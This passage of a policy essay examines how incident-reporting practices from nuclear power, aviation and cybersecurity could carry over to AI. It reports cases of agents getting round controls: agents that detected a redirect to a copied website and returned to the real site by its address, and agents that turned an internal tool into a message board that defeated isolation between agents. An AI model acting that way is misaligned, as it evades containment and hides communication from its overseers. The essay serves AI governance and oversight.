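According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects near misses involving AI. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and appointed an official to design a process. The accompanying federal guidance on responding to incidents during training is voluntary. A workable duty to disclose would still need a list of reportable conditions and would have to apply during testing.

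### Trend reports

A trend report requires a consistent way of counting failures, a measure of exposure, and a baseline chosen in advance. Exposure should be easy to measure for a company that runs its own model, since its servers handle every conversation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and found that major providers already had the underlying technology for 15 of them in commercial service. But the finding depends on the cooperation of the company running the model and does not extend to copies people run on their own computers. Inspecting individual conversations also intrudes on users' privacy.

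Counting failures is harder. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, but don't answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 people the same dangerous advice about a medicine. An investigator looking for the cause needs one record, while an analyst testing for a trend needs all 500. A report could serve both by giving each suspected cause an identifier and recording how many failures fall under it.

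Existing definitions do not fully cover failures that recur across different AI systems. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), which set out categories for the AI Incident Database, defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. Failures with the same cause in two companies' models would not count as variants, although that is the pattern a regulator is best placed to find.

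Automated monitoring will also miss some events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Even so, developers could adopt most of the EU's approach to medical device trends now, by publishing an expected rate and a test for each important type of failure before release. This practice would carry over poorly to models that anyone can download, because no one has the exposure figures for them.

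### Extent-of-cause reviews

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, other AI developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is encouraging evidence that checking for similar incidents after a breach elsewhere can work for AI. It also suggests that earlier monitoring was inadequate, since the developers apparently had enough information to find the incidents once they knew what to look for.

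A full review requires knowing the cause of a failure, but AI developers often know only how the model behaved. Ortega notes that no current tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. Investigators can still narrow the search by using a framework that Sidhu and colleagues describe. It sorts the causes of agent failures into the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as the tools it can use; and errors of reasoning, such as misreading a request. If the developer suspects the training, it should check other models trained in the same way, and if it suspects a tool, it should check every agent that can use it.

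A failure can recur when the remedy is too narrow. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), a personal blog post that summarises reports by both organisations involved, describes a case from October. Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back twice. The redirection closed one route to the site but did not change the impossible task or the instruction never to give up.

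An AI equivalent of the nuclear industry's corrective action rules would require a developer that finds a failure in one model to search its other models, tests and products for the same behaviour, and to record where it looked.

### Notices to everyone with the same weakness

A company that sells access to a model through its own servers is even better placed to deal with a shared weakness than Airbus was with the A320 software, because it knows its customers and can often correct the model for all of them at once. But it usually cannot warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness, because it does not know how they trained their models.

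There may be nobody to notify about a failure in a downloadable model. Matias and Zhang point to June 2026 work by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer has a list of everyone with a copy of such a model, and those people can ignore a warning.

Cybersecurity is a more relevant precedent than aviation. Gailmard and colleagues report that a US government pilot scheme begun in 2022 warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which led to over three million vulnerabilities being fixed. Software owners can often install a patch, but Wei and Heim caution that an AI safety problem may have no such simple fix. A detailed warning can also teach attackers how to exploit the flaw. An AI notice would therefore need to recommend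 something the recipient can do immediately, such as withdrawing a tool from an agent or having a person approve its actions.

Whoever sends it would also need to receive reports from the whole industry. US cybersecurity is a poor model for this because 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Ortega proposes giving one agency the power to make every relevant developer adopt the lessons of an incident. He compares this with the fire safety rules that the NRC introduced in 1980 after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

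### Independent investigation and protected reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations after the Hugging Face breach as useful but limited, voluntary and incomplete. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

An investigator needs access to records and systems, technical skill, and no stake in the result. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB because it has no power to regulate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended an investigative safety board for significant AI incidents. Under Ortega's proposal, the government could query the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and read the developer's documents. A draft bill from Anthropic would require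 developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Routine reviews might find a weakness early, but after a failure, investigators would still need to reconstruct what happened.

Protected reporting may be harder to transfer to AI. NASA's confidential scheme for aviation has received more than two million reports. The US railway regulator copied the scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example. AI developers compete intensely and guard technical information, and the industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

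Removing names from a report may not hide its source well. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so colleagues and competitors could often guess where the report came from. Employees of AI companies would probably need confidentiality, legal protection against retaliation, and a recipient with no power to punish their employer.

### An illustration: the single-cause criterion reworded for AI

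An AI version of the nuclear criterion on shared causes in different systems might read as follows. This is an illustration, not a rule that any authority has proposed:

> A developer or operator must report any event or condition in which one cause defeated, or could reasonably have been expected to defeat, two or more safeguards or deployments. It need not report a shared dependency if its pre-release safety case describes the effects of losing that dependency. It also need not report errors of a type and frequency that it stated before release.

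Waymo's faulty software release of August 2025 would probably meet this test. One change affected thousands of cars, and Waymo is unlikely to have declared passing a stopped school bus an acceptable error. The exclusion for known dependencies probably would not apply. Waymo knew that every car ran identical software, but the exclusion also requires the company to have described the effects, which Waymo had not foreseen.

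The result depends on treating each car as a deployment. If the whole fleet is one deployment, the fault is reportable only if it also defeated two safeguards. Counting each car separately, however, means that nearly every software fault in a fleet affects two or more deployments, so whether a fault is reportable depends mostly on the exclusion for expected errors. The criterion also might not have produced an earlier report, because Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and a 60-day deadline like the nuclear one could have expired after the company decided on a recall in early December.

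It is less clear whether the January 2026 event would be reportable. The remote worker's wrong answer looks like one cause defeating two safeguards, the software's caution and the human check. But if Waymo had forecast a certain rate of wrong answers, a single mistake would fall under the exclusion. A confusing screen that misled many workers would be reportable, but one event isn't enough to tell whether the cause was an isolated mistake or a confusing screen.

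The criterion would have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents made out of an internal tool before the Hugging Face breach. The board had already defeated the isolation between agents, and it could reasonably have been expected to help them defeat the limits on their access to outside networks. OpenAI would have had to report the board at the latest when it reappeared after the first fix. The criterion would have filled a gap in present law by requiring a report even without harm or deception.

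Its weakest word is "cause". If the cause was the badly secured tool, the board was unrelated to the messages on the German wiki, but if it was the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate, the two might be one repeated failure. More broadly still, if the cause was training, which influences everything a model does, all bad outputs would share a cause. One solution is to define the cause as whatever a remedy must change to prevent a recurrence. By that definition, the board's return suggests that the tool was not the whole cause.

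Companies that want to avoid reporting would also try to use the exclusions. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. An exclusion for expected errors would need careful drafting, because a developer could otherwise declare a very high error rate before release and never have to report anything below it.

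### Objections to the transfer

**Report overload.** Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, an authority that received 100 reports of harm a year could expect as many as 30,000 near misses. Gailmard and colleagues would begin by requiring reports of a few severe types of event and accepting voluntary reports of the rest. This would limit the number of reports, but a rule that covers only severe harm would miss the harmless repetitions that often come first. Requiring reports only of a few well-defined conditions, such as an agent escaping its test environment, would reduce the number without that disadvantage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also calls for tools to filter out spurious reports.

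A company may fear that its report will be used against it in court. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would hinder both reporting and investigation. Lawmakers can protect the report itself while still letting courts examine the underlying logs and the company's conduct. They should not protect everything, because accountability also has benefits. One study found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 per cent on average under laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

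**Trade secrets.** A full investigation may need information about how a model was trained, which developers have been reluctant to disclose, but a useful public warning usually does not. OpenAI could have told other companies, without revealing anything about the model, that agents were using a software distribution tool to exchange messages. The regulator could keep the technical details confidential, but secrecy can also be dangerous. Manufacturers of other products have used protective court orders and confidential settlements to hide defects from the public.

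**Fast-changing models.** A developer may have replaced a model before anyone finishes investigating it. The report is still useful if the next model has the same weakness and the developer has kept the old version and its logs. Reporting rules can also become outdated, so Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews and expiry dates. They note that California has amended its data breach law to cover new kinds of information, such as biometric data. But frequent changes make it hard to compare one year with the next. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Categories should last longer if they are based on what a system did rather than how it works.

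*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the analogy can still supply concepts and warnings, and that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

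Much of that debate concerns weapons and treaties, which have little to do with how power plants report equipment failures. The more relevant differences are that in nuclear power, a regulator approves the reactor's design analysis, the plant's owner controls the equipment, and engineers can usually disassemble failed parts. Ortega justifies borrowing from nuclear power, aviation and biology mainly by arguing that AI could also kill thousands of people. That is a good reason to want early reports, but it does not show that the same rules would produce them. The escape rule for genetic engineering is easier to borrow than the single-cause criterion because it requires neither an approved analysis nor a known cause.
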